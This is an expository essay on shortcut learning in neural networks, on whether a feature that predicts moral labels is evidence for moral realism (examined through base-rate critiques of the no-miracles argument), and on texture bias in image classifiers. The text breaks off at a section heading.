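# Shortcut learning and the base rate of predictive but unreal learned concepts

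## Features, labels and the properties they are taken to track

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning system gives right answers by relying on something other than what its makers intended. An image classifier that seems to recognise cows, for example, may be responding mostly to grass. Computer scientists treat this as an engineering fault, but it also bears on a question in moral philosophy. A neural network can learn to predict which actions people call wrong, and some quantity inside it may then rise for descriptions of theft and fall for descriptions of kindness. If that quantity predicts well, is that evidence that wrongness is real? A network that predicts well has usually picked up something, but in many cases of shortcut learning it was not what people had assumed.

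### Why training rewards any cue that predicts

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, and computes an output, such as "cow" or "camel". Developers assemble a training set of example inputs, each with a label, which is the answer somebody has decided is correct for that example. An automatic procedure then repeatedly adjusts the values to reduce the network's errors on those examples, so nobody writes the rule that leads from input to output.

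A label is a word or code that people intend to name a target property, such as being a cow, having pneumonia or being wrong. Training uses the labels, so it depends on the target property only to the extent that the people who wrote the labels were good at spotting it.

A feature is a quantity the network computes between input and output (a single artificial neuron, a weighted combination of many neurons, or some larger component) that responds to a pattern in the input. A predictive feature helps the network give the right answer on data like its training data. Researchers often also use "feature" for the pattern in the input, which can be confusing, and "cue" is a better word for that. Grass in a photograph is a cue, and the quantity inside the network that rises when grass appears is a feature. A core feature responds to part of what the label names, such as the shape of a cow's head.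 A spurious feature responds to something that occurs alongside the target property but isn't part of it.

The labels do not favour core features. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the training procedure finds. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, collected many odd failures that result from this. Training a network to tell categories apart selects any cue that separates them in the training data, whether or not it is related to what defines the categories. If most of the cows in the photographs stand on grass, the network can use grass to identify cows. Such a network can then miss a cow on a beach, or label an empty green hillside as a herd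 of grazing sheep.

Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) note in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* that models tend to rely on a spurious cue when the relevant cues are noisier. On such data the spurious cue is the better predictor, so using it is not a failure to learn from the data. They also distinguish two sources of spurious cues. Some come from links that hold in the world at large. Waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds, for example, so a watery background is informative about the bird anywhere. Others come from how the data was collected, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. A network can use either kind, and a high score does not show which it has used.

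### Nested sets of decision rules

Geirhos and colleagues arrange decision rules in nested sets. The outermost set contains every possible rule, most of them useless. The next set contains the rules that give the right answers on the training set, including rules that only memorise it. A smaller set contains the rules that also pass a standard test on fresh examples from the same source, which developers usually obtain by holding back a random part of the data. The innermost set contains the intended solution, the rule people wanted, which keeps working when conditions change.

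A shortcut is a decision rule that passes the standard test but fails when conditions change, because it relies on spurious features. Exposing one requires a shifted test, which uses data where the usual link between cue and label has been broken. "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a simple network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller than the stars, so the network could tell them apart by shape, position or size.

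| Rule | Training pictures | Standard test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails |
| Memorise each training picture | passes | fails | fails |
| Go by position in the frame | passes | passes | fails once position varies freely |
| Count the white pixels | passes | passes | fails once size varies freely |
| Go by shape | passes | passes | passes |

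The network learned to rely on position. It did very well on new pictures with the old layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the layout changed. A person would have relied on shape, but nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was what mattered. A network designed to treat all parts of the frame alike could not have taken this shortcut, so what a network learns depends on its architecture as well as its data.

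Animals also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that found their way through a maze, apparently by distinguishing subtle differences of colour. This was surprising because a rat's retina supports crude colour vision at best. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and when the experimenters controlled for odour, the apparent colour vision disappeared. The story reached Geirhos and colleagues as a personal communication from the early 1990s, so it is useful as an illustration but should not carry weight as data. The rats' success was genuine and the odours were real, and the experimenters' only mistake was in what they took the success to show.

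Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and Steinmann and colleagues observe that if someone wanted birds sorted by habitat, the background would become the relevant cue and the beak the spurious one. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers to see how researchers use the word "spurious". In 44% of them it meant that the correlation fails to generalise, and in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task (a paper could count under more than one heading). Only 4% used a causal definition, the textbook one in statistics.

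Whether a correlation counts as "spurious" depends on someone's purpose, and "spurious" does not mean "unreal". In Bell and Wang's example, moonlight at its brightest predicts the range of the tides because the phase of the moon drives both. The correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense, since changing the tide would not change the light. Yet the tide, the light and the moon all exist, and the correlation is stable enough to be useful.

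### Three ways a predictive feature can fall short

Most documented shortcuts are cases of mistracking, in which a feature responds to a real property other than the target property. For example, a man looks out of his window each morning and, if the pavement is wet, concludes that it rained overnight. He is usually right for years, until the council starts washing the street. Wetness and rain are both real properties, but he was tracking wetness while believing that he tracked rain.

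A predictive feature may also respond to a pattern too contrived to count as what philosophers call a natural property, one that groups things by some genuine likeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* contrasts being electrically charged with being electrically charged and not part of a fish, and being green with being "grue". Nelson Goodman invented the term "grue" for anything that is either green and observed before a certain time or blue and not observed before it. Until that time, everything observed to be green is also grue, so past observations fit both descriptions equally well. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, applies this puzzle to deep learning and calls for a theory of the artifacts that networks exploit.

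A new garden helper learns which plants the owner pulls up as weeds, and within a month he predicts her choices almost every time. If he concludes that "weed" names a botanical kind, he is wrong, because the weeds include dandelions, oak seedlings and a self-sown tomato in the rose bed. All that sets these plants apart from the others is that the owner does not want them there.

How bad this kind of failure is depends on what counts as a property. The philosopher David Lewis accepted that any set of things, however arbitrary, has a corresponding property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* quotes his complaint that properties so plentiful carve reality at the joints, "and everywhere else as well". If all of these properties count as real, then every feature in every network tracks a real property, namely whatever it responds to, and the claim that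 a moral feature tracks something real is trivially true. A moral realist presumably wants more than that. Lewis's solution was that properties differ objectively in how natural they are, but some philosophers doubt that any such ranking exists apart from human interests.

The remaining possibility is the missing target, where the label names nothing real, however well anyone can predict it. Suppose a network learns from photographs of living rooms on Christmas Eve, and children label each photograph the next morning according to whether Father Christmas came. The network could predict the labels very well from a tree, stockings and a mince pie, even though Father Christmas does not exist. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language essay by three of the 2020 paper's authors, says that networks "will often find solutions no matter whether the task is well-substantiated", and that high performance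 can never justify the assumptions behind a task.

The Christmas network also shows why a missing target is so hard to detect by testing. Its features track something real, the signs that adults in a household are about to put out presents. The network fails a shifted test on houses that have trees and stockings but where nobody has bought presents, and its developers conclude that the tree was a spurious cue. They collect better data, and a later version learns to respond to signs of present-buying parents. That version might pass every shifted test, even though Father Christmas does not exist. Geirhos and colleagues require a good shifted test to have a well-defined intended solution. This is easy to supply for a picture of a cow on a beach, because anyone can see the cow, but in the Christmas case the only source of new labels is more children. Whether a feature passes or fails a shifted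 test therefore does not settle whether its target exists.

### Moral realism and its rivals

Philosophers disagree about whether "wrong" names a real property, as "cow" does, or one that nothing has, as "visited by Father Christmas" does. Moral realists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines them, hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of those claims are true. The stronger version, which is the one at issue from here on, adds that they are true independently of what anyone thinks. The encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates this independence with a diamond, which is made of carbon whatever anyone thinks, although its price depends on people's opinions. Realists in the stronger sense think wrongness is mind-independent, like the diamond's composition. Non-objectivists, including constructivists, agree that there are moral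 facts but think they are mind-dependent, like its price. Error theorists hold that moral claims purport to report facts but are never true, because the world contains nothing of the required kind, just as it contains no phlogiston. Non-cognitivists deny that moral claims purport to report facts. In their view, to say that stealing is wrong is, roughly, to express disapproval of it, so the question of what property "wrong" names does not arise.

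Realists also disagree about what moral facts are. Naturalists hold that they are natural facts, meaning facts that broadly scientific methods can investigate. A well-known version of this view is Cornell realism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), Cornell realists compare goodness to healthiness, a complicated property that nobody sees directly but that has typical causes and effects, and they hold that a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of it. Oliveira and Perrine's *Cornell Realism, Explanation, and Natural Properties*, which argues against the view, summarizes it as the claim that ethical talk is about the same kinds of things as scientific talk. On the usual reading, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism*, non-naturalists hold that moral properties exist but are neither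 identical with natural properties nor reducible to them. "Natural" has a different meaning in this dispute than it does in Lewis, so a non-naturalist about ethics can consistently say that goodness is perfectly natural in Lewis's sense, meaning that it is one of the fundamental properties of reality.

The distinction matters because evidence from neural networks is much more useful to a naturalist than to a non-naturalist. If "wrong" refers to whatever property regulates the word's use, then a feature that predicts the word's use is a sensible place to look for that property. A non-naturalist has less reason to expect such a search to find the property, and a failed search would do less damage to their view.

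### The inference from prediction to reality

Written out in full, the reasoning that leads from a successful moral feature to moral realism needs more steps than it seems to at first:

1. A network contains a feature that helps it predict which actions people label "wrong", on data like its training data.
2. When a feature predicts a label well, it tracks the property that the label names.
3. So this feature tracks wrongness.
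4. A feature can track a property only if the property exists and some things have it.
5. So wrongness exists, and some actions are wrong.
6. The property that this feature tracks does not depend on what anyone thinks.
7. So some actions are wrong whatever anyone thinks.

Shortcut learning provides counterexamples to step 2, in which a feature predicted a label well but tracked something else. Steps 3 onward depend on step 2, so they lose their support. Realism may still be true, but this argument no longer establishes it.

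Step 2 also combines two assumptions. The first is that the label names a real property, and the second is that the feature tracks that property rather than something correlated with it. The example of the cow and the grass is evidence against the second assumption but not the first, since cows are real. An error theorist about morality denies the first, holding that moral labels name nothing real. Cases like the cow don't show whether the error theorist is right, however many there are and whether or not a realist can explain them away.

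A defender of the inference cannot assume that "wrong" names a property, since that is most of what the argument is meant to establish. The defender has to argue that good prediction is itself evidence that the property exists. Philosophers have already debated a version of this claim. Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that people would hold the same moral beliefs whether or not there were moral facts, so the beliefs are no evidence for the facts. Nicholas Sturgeon replied in 1985 that moral facts do explain things, and that Hitler's depravity, for example, explains what he did. The same dispute applies to a network that learns from human moral judgements, because its labels come from the people whose beliefs Harman had in mind.

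Non-objectivists can accept steps 1 to 5 and reject step 6. They hold that wrongness depends on human attitudes, so a network trained on those attitudes should be fairly good at tracking it, just as the garden helper became good at recognizing weeds. Catalogues of shortcuts cannot show whether step 6 is correct.

Step 2 is false as an exceptionless rule, since a feature can predict cows well and still miss a cow on a beach. Its defender would probably make the weaker claim that features that predict well usually track what their labels name. How strongly one feature's predictive success supports its label then depends on what proportion of predictive features don't track what their labels name.

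## Why an argument from predictive success needs a base rate

The inference from good prediction to a real property resembles an argument about theories in the philosophy of science. Quantum electrodynamics, the physics of light and charged matter, predicts the magnetic moment of an electron to better than one part in a billion. It is hard to believe that a theory could do this while being badly wrong about electrons. J. J. C. Smart made this argument in the 1960s, and Hilary Putnam gave it its best-known wording in 1975, when he wrote that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle" (quoted in Dyck, 2023, *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*).

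Putnam meant scientific realism, the view that our best scientific theories are at least approximately true. Someone can hold that view and reject moral realism, or the reverse. But a person who argues that wrongness is real because a moral feature predicts successfully is making the same kind of argument as Putnam, and philosophers of science have worked out in some detail when that kind of argument fails.

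### The missing number

Let T stand for "this theory is approximately true" and S for "this theory predicts successfully". P(S | T) is then the probability that the theory succeeds, given that it is true. Written this way, the no-miracles argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. P(S | T) is high, because true theories tend to succeed.
2. P(S | ¬T) is low, because a false theory (¬ means "not") would need a miracle to succeed.
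3. So P(T | S) is high, which means that a successful theory is probably true.

Colin Howson objected in 2000 that the conclusion does not follow. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for turning a conditional probability around, gives

$$P(T \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(S \mid T)\,P(T) + P(S \mid \neg T)\,P(\neg T)}$$

The premises are about P(S | T) and P(S | ¬T), but not the base rate P(T), which is the share of all theories that are true, whether or not they predict well. If false theories sometimes succeed, a small enough P(T) makes P(T | S) small too.

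Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, explain the need for a base rate with a medical test. One person in 1,000 has a certain disease. Everyone who has it tests positive, and so do 5% of the people who don't. Out of 1,000 people, then, the one who is ill tests positive, and so do about 50 of the 999 who are healthy. A patient who tests positive therefore has about a 1 in 51 chance of being ill, or 2%. Dyck reports that people most often answer 95% to questions of this kind, and Magnus and Callender cite a study in which physicians made the same mistake.

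A positive result is still informative, because it multiplies the odds of illness by 20 (1 divided by 0.05), from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 50. Predictive success could be equally strong evidence for a theory and still leave it probably false.

This gap is easy to miss because it seems to close once the realist adds a premise everyone accepts, that the theory under discussion is very likely to be successful. If that probability is 0.9, and the probability of success is 0.95 for true theories and 0.05 for false ones, the theory's chance of being true given its success is 0.997. But the 0.9 has to be the share of successful theories in the whole population this one comes from, and the premise is only about this one theory. A doctor would make the same mistake by reasoning that the probability of a positive result is 1 because the patient tested positive.

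### The same mistake on the other side

The best-known argument against scientific realism is the pessimistic induction. Larry Laudan wrote in 1981 that for every successful past theory we still take to be about real things, one could find half a dozen other successful theories that were not. Chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, and physicists explained heat by a fluid called caloric, but neither substance exists. If six in seven successful theories of the past were false, the successful theories of today probably are too.

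Magnus and Callender, following an argument Peter Lewis published in 2001, reply that this also neglects the base rate. In the medical example, 50 of the 51 positive results are wrong, which is far worse than Laudan's six in seven, yet the test gives a false positive for only one healthy person in 20. An equally accurate test would produce Laudan's ratio if one past theory in 121 had been true, because the true one would succeed and so would six of the 120 false ones. Laudan's history is therefore compatible with success being a good sign of truth in a period when true theories were rare.

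The realist can add that true theories are more common now because scientific methods have improved. Dyck compares this to testing for a rare disease that mostly affects children of Scandinavian descent. A positive result means little for a random member of the public but may mean a lot for one of these children.

Laudan's count would still be useful if it were accurate. It measures how often successful theories in one population were false, and that rate can be used without further calculation for another successful theory from the same population. The problem is applying it to a different population, which Magnus and Callender compare to pouring half the balls from one urn into another, drawing only from the second, and then stating what is in the first.

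### How much of the dilemma holds

Magnus and Callender pose a dilemma for anyone who wants to repair the no-miracles argument. If we have some way of knowing roughly what share of our current theories are true, we already have independent grounds for believing those theories, and the argument is superfluous. If we don't, the realist has to assume that the share is substantial, which is just what the anti-realist denies.

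I think the charge of begging the question is right.

The charge of superfluity holds only where the method that yields the base rate would settle the individual case just as easily. A health service that knows that one person in 1,000 has a disease can still use the test to help find out who has it. The service may have learned the base rate by examining a few thousand people at great expense. Likewise, if historians established that a quarter of the theories in a field were true, predictive success could still help to identify which ones.

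Doctors can also check a medical test by seeing who eventually develops symptoms of the disease. Magnus and Callender point out that a true theory shows no such later sign that it is true. They therefore prefer "retail" arguments, about particular things such as atoms, to "wholesale" arguments about science in general. For example, when physicists looked for the W particle, ordinary collisions could leave similar traces, but physicists could estimate how often that would happen using separately tested theories of those collisions. A cow classifier is also a retail case, since people can check whether a photograph shows a cow.

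### Attempts to do without the base rate

Some realists reply that they only claim that the well-established theories of mature sciences are probably true, and that the base rate of truth is surely higher among these than among all the theories anyone writes down. It may be higher, but theories become well established largely by succeeding. Nearly every theory in this narrower population succeeds, whether it is true or false, so P(S | ¬T) is close to 1 and the second premise fails. In Magnus and Callender's terms, the realist has avoided base-rate neglect but introduced selection bias.

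Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, objects that Howson's charge assumes random sampling, and that scientists do not pick theories at random. On this view, the high success rate of science is evidence that scientists' methods favour true theories. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, agrees with critics that such a bias puts no lower limit on the base rate. If one conceivable theory in a million is true, and scientific method makes a true theory a hundred times more likely to be tested than a false one, then only about one tested theory in 10,000 is true. Dyck adds that the false theories that survive selection are probably the better ones, so the probability that a false theory succeeds, P(S | ¬T), is likely to rise too.

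*The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy*, a 2022 conference talk, argues that people commit this fallacy only when they have access to the base rate, and that nobody has access to this one. That may clear realists of carelessness, but without the base rate they still cannot conclude that a successful theory is probably true, just as a doctor who has no idea how common a disease is cannot tell a patient that she probably has it.

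Stathis Psillos argued in 2009 that good reasoners sometimes rightly ignore base rates. He used an example from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a taxi hits someone at night and drives away. The city's taxis are 85% green and 15% blue, and a witness who identifies the colour correctly 80% of the time says the taxi was blue. Most people put the chance that it was blue at 80%. The correct answer is 41%, because in 100 such accidents the witness would say "blue" 29 times and be right in 12 of those.

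Psillos suggests that a witness who knows blue taxis are rare will take care before reporting one, and that scientists will be just as cautious about declaring a theory true. Dyck calculates that, even with this caution, a successful theory has only a 9% chance of being true if one theory in 1,000 is true and 1% of false theories succeed. Psillos also argues that a low base rate of truth is irrelevant because truth explains success and falsity does not. Dyck replies that having a disease explains a positive test and not having it does not, yet no reputable epidemiologist would conclude that everyone who tests positive is ill.

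Psillos's last argument appeals to fairness. He argues that a court that followed the base rates would find the green taxi company liable every time, and that scientists who followed them would be unjust to their theories. But a theory cannot suffer injustice. Howson (2013) concluded in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument* that there was no realistic hope of reviving that argument.

A realist can instead give up on probabilities and argue by inference to the best explanation. On this version, a theory's truth explains its success better than anything else does, so we should accept that the theory is true. Dyck thinks that this takes away the realist's good answer to Laudan, which was that false theories occasionally succeed and there used to be a great many of them. A realist can't give that answer while insisting that success must always be explained by truth.

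### Working back from the rate of success

Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann found a more promising reply in 2018. Nobody can count the true theories without first settling the dispute, but it may be possible to count the successful ones. Some successes come from true theories and the rest from false ones, so

$$P(S) = P(S \mid T)\,P(T) + P(S \mid \neg T)\,\bigl(1 - P(T)\bigr)$$

and rearranging this gives the base rate:

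$$P(T) = \frac{P(S) - P(S \mid \neg T)}{P(S \mid T) - P(S \mid \neg T)}$$

In *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) work through an example in which true theories succeed 90% of the time, false ones succeed 10% of the time, and 30% of all theories in a field succeed. The base rate of true theories is then (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.25. Out of 1,000 theories, 250 are true and 225 of those succeed, while 750 are false and 75 of those succeed. A successful theory therefore has a 225 in 300, or 0.75, chance of being true, even though most theories fail.

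This version doesn't require anyone to know in advance which theories are true, but it needs a figure for how often false theories succeed. The result is very sensitive to that figure, which was 10% above. The table varies it and keeps the other two figures (90% and 30%) fixed.

| Success rate of false theories | Base rate of true theories | Chance that a successful theory is true |
|---|---|---|
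| 5% | 29% | 88% |
| 10% | 25% | 75% |
| 20% | 14% | 43% |
| 25% | 8% | 23% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% |

In the bottom row every theory is false, so all the successes come from false theories. Dyck cites Dawid and Hartmann's rule that a successful theory is more likely true than not whenever the overall success rate is more than twice the success rate of false theories.

Florian Boge raised two objections to this approach in 2020, and Nyström answers both. One objection was that the success of older theories may tell us nothing about a new one. In Boge's example, the fair success of a few weather forecasters in ancient Greece would not be a reason to trust a stranger just because she also talked about the weather. Nyström replies that if we know only a theory's field, we should start from the field's record and adjust our estimate with each new success or failure. Anyone who expects this theory to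 do worse has to say what is different about it. That is a fair reply within one field, but anyone arguing from photographs of cows to judgements about theft has to account for the obvious differences between the two.

Boge also pointed out that successful theories can contradict one another. Suppose that at most a tenth of a field's theories can be true because they fall into ten rival camps, at most one of which can be right. A calculated base rate of 25% is then impossible. Nyström accepts the arithmetic but attributes the problem to the assumption that false theories succeed only 10% of the time. For 30% of theories to succeed when at most 10% are true, false theories must succeed at least 23% of the time, and a successful theory has at most a 30% chance of being true. Nyström argues only that the conclusion follows from the premises and leaves open whether the premises hold.

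Dyck doubts that anyone can do the counting. It would have to include every theory that scientists seriously tested, and the gaps in the historical record are certainly not random. Philosophers also disagree about how to classify known theories. The nineteenth-century wave theory of light made several successful predictions, but it relied on an ether that does not exist. Cornelis Menke uses the theory to support the no-miracles argument, while Laudan uses it against realism. Neural networks are easier to count, since researchers can train as many as they can afford and record the failures.

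### The argument applied to neural networks

Rowbottom and colleagues mainly argue that anyone who accepts the no-miracles argument for theories should also accept it for successful AI systems. Their example is AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. In a competition against other systems, its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångström, roughly the width of an atom, while the runner-up's was 2.8. A network does not consist of sentences that could be true or false, so Rowbottom and colleagues replace "approximately true" with "accurately represents its target", as a map can. Their premises are that a system will probably succeed if it accurately represents its target and probably won't if it doesn't. They argue only that both versions of the argument are sound or neither is, and they allow that a critic might use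 the AI version to discredit the original.

The paper does not discuss shortcut learning. Its closest example is a hypothetical AlphaFold 2 that systematically misrepresents proteins, perhaps by violating the rules of geometry, and would therefore be much less likely to predict well. That is plausible, but a shortcut is a different kind of error. A network that identifies cows by detecting grass may represent grass very accurately, and it can succeed without a miracle. Shortcut learning therefore counts directly against the premise that systems rarely succeed without representing their targets.

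How much predictive success counts as evidence depends on what we mean by success. Three rules for telling stars from moons passed the standard test, but only the intended one also passed the shifted test. These rules are an illustration rather than a sample, but shifted tests generally give shortcuts less chance to succeed, so passing a shifted test is better evidence. Rowbottom and colleagues restrict their argument to systems with many successful new predictions. New photographs from the same source are new only in a weak sense, because the cows in them are still standing on grass and a system that relies on the grass can still label them correctly.

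Rowbottom and colleagues also note that a model can look inaccurate because people have misidentified its target, and that it is not always obvious what an AI system has learned to represent. A defender of the argument could therefore reply that the cow classifier's real target is grass. But the argument would then show only that the network tracks something, not necessarily what its label names.

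A network's predictive success also does not show that each of its parts is accurate. Urbain Le Verrier predicted the existence of Neptune in 1846 with help from the Titius-Bode law, a supposed rule about the spacing of the planets that is far from true. Rowbottom and colleagues conclude that a predictive success supports the accuracy of the whole apparatus behind it but does not require each part to be accurate. A moral feature is one part of a large network, so an argument about the network does not apply to the feature without evidence of what the feature contributes.

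A later paper from the same project, *Explaining AI's successes* (2026), draws a weaker conclusion, that predictive success supports the existence of "quasi-representations", which would count as representations if they were about something. Its example is the weather-forecasting system GraphCast. This conclusion is easier to defend, and anti-realists can accept it, which the paper counts as an advantage. But it is less useful to a moral realist, because an argument for quasi-representations does not establish whether a feature is about wrongness or about the words people use when they disapprove.

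Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw a stronger conclusion about features. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a network does by working out the steps inside it. They argue that networks could hardly predict new data so well if their representations did not at least roughly correspond to entities in the world, and that we should therefore be realists about features. They refer readers to Dawid and Hartmann for the mathematics but do not estimate any of the probabilities. In a footnote, they concede that models sometimes memorise answers or rely on faulty heuristics, but they do not say how often.

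They also give three conditions, adapted from Jacqueline Harding, for saying that activity in a network represents a property. The activity must carry information about the property, and the network must use that information in its task. Inserting the activity when the property is absent must also make the network more likely to act as if the property were present.

A grass feature can meet all three conditions for "cow". In photographs where cows stand on grass, it carries information about cows. Removing it makes the network worse at finding cows, and copying its activity into the network while it processes a picture of an empty beach makes the network more likely to answer "cow". The feature also meets all three conditions for "grass", and only photographs that show one without the other can reveal which it tracks.

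### Three quantities that a case might supply

For features, the calculation involves three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- **The base rate** (b) is the share of all the features under consideration, predictive or not, that track their target property.
- **The false-success rate** (q) is the chance that a feature that does not track its target property predicts well anyway.
- **The failure rate** (f) is the share of predictive features that do not track their target property.

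If h is the chance that a feature that does track its target predicts well, then

$$f = \frac{q\,(1-b)}{q\,(1-b) + h\,b}$$

With the figures from Rowbottom and colleagues (b = 0.25, q = 0.1, h = 0.9), the failure rate is 25%. With those from the medical example (b = 0.001, q = 0.05, h = 1), it is 98%, even though q is half as large, because the base rate is much lower.

A single documented shortcut shows only that q is above zero. To estimate q, researchers would have to take features they know are off target and count how many predict well. To estimate f, they would have to take predictive features, chosen without regard to whether anything had gone wrong, and check what each one tracks, as the counts across the ImageNet photograph collection do. A list of famous failures can't be used to estimate either figure, because people chose the cases because they failed. Someone who knows f for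 the right population doesn't need b or q, but applying that f to moral features requires explaining why it should be the same there.

These quantities also depend on the kind of failure. Counting grass features in cow classifiers gives a rate of mistracking, whereas a missing target is a fact about the label. Either all the features that predict "wrong" have a missing target or none do, depending on whether "wrong" names something real. The base rate for missing targets is therefore based on the share of labels that name something real. That share is 100% in a collection of photographs of cows, vans and teapots, because the people who chose the labels already knew that those things exist.

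## Texture in image classifiers

The most famous case of apparent mistracking in image classifiers involves texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch et al., 2018) reported that several standard networks recognised objects mainly by texture, such as the look of a cat's fur. Researchers had widely assumed that classifiers recognise a cat much as people do, by combining edges into ears and paws and then into the shape of a whole animal. Later experiments have complicated the finding, and researchers still disagree about it.

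### A cat in elephant skin

The networks were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with many small pattern detectors and combine the results layer by layer. There were already signs that they didn't need shape to classify images. They could still label pictures after researchers scrambled the parts, and they did badly on line drawings. Even a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of the photographs in ImageNet.

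But a network might fail on a line drawing just because its training included none. Geirhos and colleagues therefore wanted images that looked roughly like photographs but had the shape of one object and the texture of another. They made them by style transfer, which uses a network's internal activity to describe the layout of one picture (which contours lie where) and the texture of a second (which small patterns tend to occur together, wherever they are). A computer then adjusts a new image until it matches both descriptions. Given a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin, it produces a cat with grey, wrinkled skin.

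The researchers combined 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck, into 1,280 images. A single bottle has no texture comparable to fur, so for the bottle texture they used a photograph of many bottles side by side. They used only photographs that all four networks in the study labelled correctly.

Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. Their instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. The four networks, which dated from 2012 to 2015, labelled the same images. The researchers then calculated each observer's shape bias:

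$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

Here n_shape is the number of answers that matched the image's shape, and n_texture is the number that matched its texture. Answers that matched neither don't count, nor do images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

| Observer | Answers by shape | Answers by texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
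| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

ResNet-50's top three predictions for the cat with elephant skin were Indian elephant, lemur and black swan. The researchers told another group of people to ignore shape and click on the texture, but the group still showed a substantial shape bias. The networks' texture bias was weaker when the researchers filled plain silhouettes with texture instead of using style transfer, so the measured bias depended partly on how the images were made.

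### Retraining on painted photographs

The bias toward texture might have come from ImageNet, since texture alone was nearly enough to label its photographs. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues gave each photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting. A lemur in the altered images keeps its outline, but its fur is replaced by brushstrokes that don't help identify the animal. Training ResNet-50 on these images raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%.

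The repainted collection can also test how well a network trained on ordinary photographs handles a change in its input. The standard ResNet-50 had the right label among its top five for 93% of ordinary photographs but only 16% of repainted ones. For the retrained network, the figures were 83% and 79%. The retrained network was also more accurate than the standard one under most kinds of distortion, such as added noise, but less accurate under blur. A network trained on both collections and then again on the ordinary one was slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs than the standard network, and clearly better at locating objects in a scene.

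CNNs can therefore learn to use shape, but ordinary training does little to encourage this. Geirhos and colleagues asked, "If textures are sufficient, why should a CNN learn much else?", suggesting that standard networks may be taking a shortcut.

Hermann (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced much of the bias to how developers prepare training images. They usually train on random crops of each photograph, and a small crop may show plenty of fur but no outline. With larger crops and some added blur, noise and colour distortion, networks classified by shape most of the time. Hermann could also recover shape information from the internal activity of networks that mostly classified by texture, which showed that these networks represented shape but seldom used it to classify images.

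### Higher scores in later networks

Later systems scored much higher on the same images. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape bias of 87% for a very large vision transformer, a type of network that compares distant parts of an image directly. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) tested three image generators repurposed as classifiers, which scored between 92% and 99%, the same range as individual people.

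Systems that combine vision with a language model scored in between. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, found scores from about 53% to 74% when they asked such models to choose a label from a list. They could move one model's score between 49% and 72% just by rewording the question, with little effect on its accuracy.

Older designs can also reach high shape-bias scores with different training. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) started training a ResNet-50 on blurred, low-contrast, nearly colourless images and gradually sharpened them, following measurements of how human eyesight develops. Its shape bias reached 90%, compared with 34% for the same network with ordinary training.

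A network with a high shape-bias score can still be poor at recognising shapes. Lu and colleagues also tested networks on pictures of natural scenes arranged to form a hidden abstract shape. A standard ResNet-50 identified 9% of the hidden shapes, one trained on style-transferred images 14%, and one with the infant-like training 36%. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square tiles, arranged, for example, as a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A network got credit only for labelling both correctly. Training on stylised images raised shape bias a great deal but made little or no difference to the score on this test.

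Shape bias is a ratio, so it rises when a network gets worse at using texture, even if it gets no better at using shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%, and another that identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%.

### Removing one cue at a time

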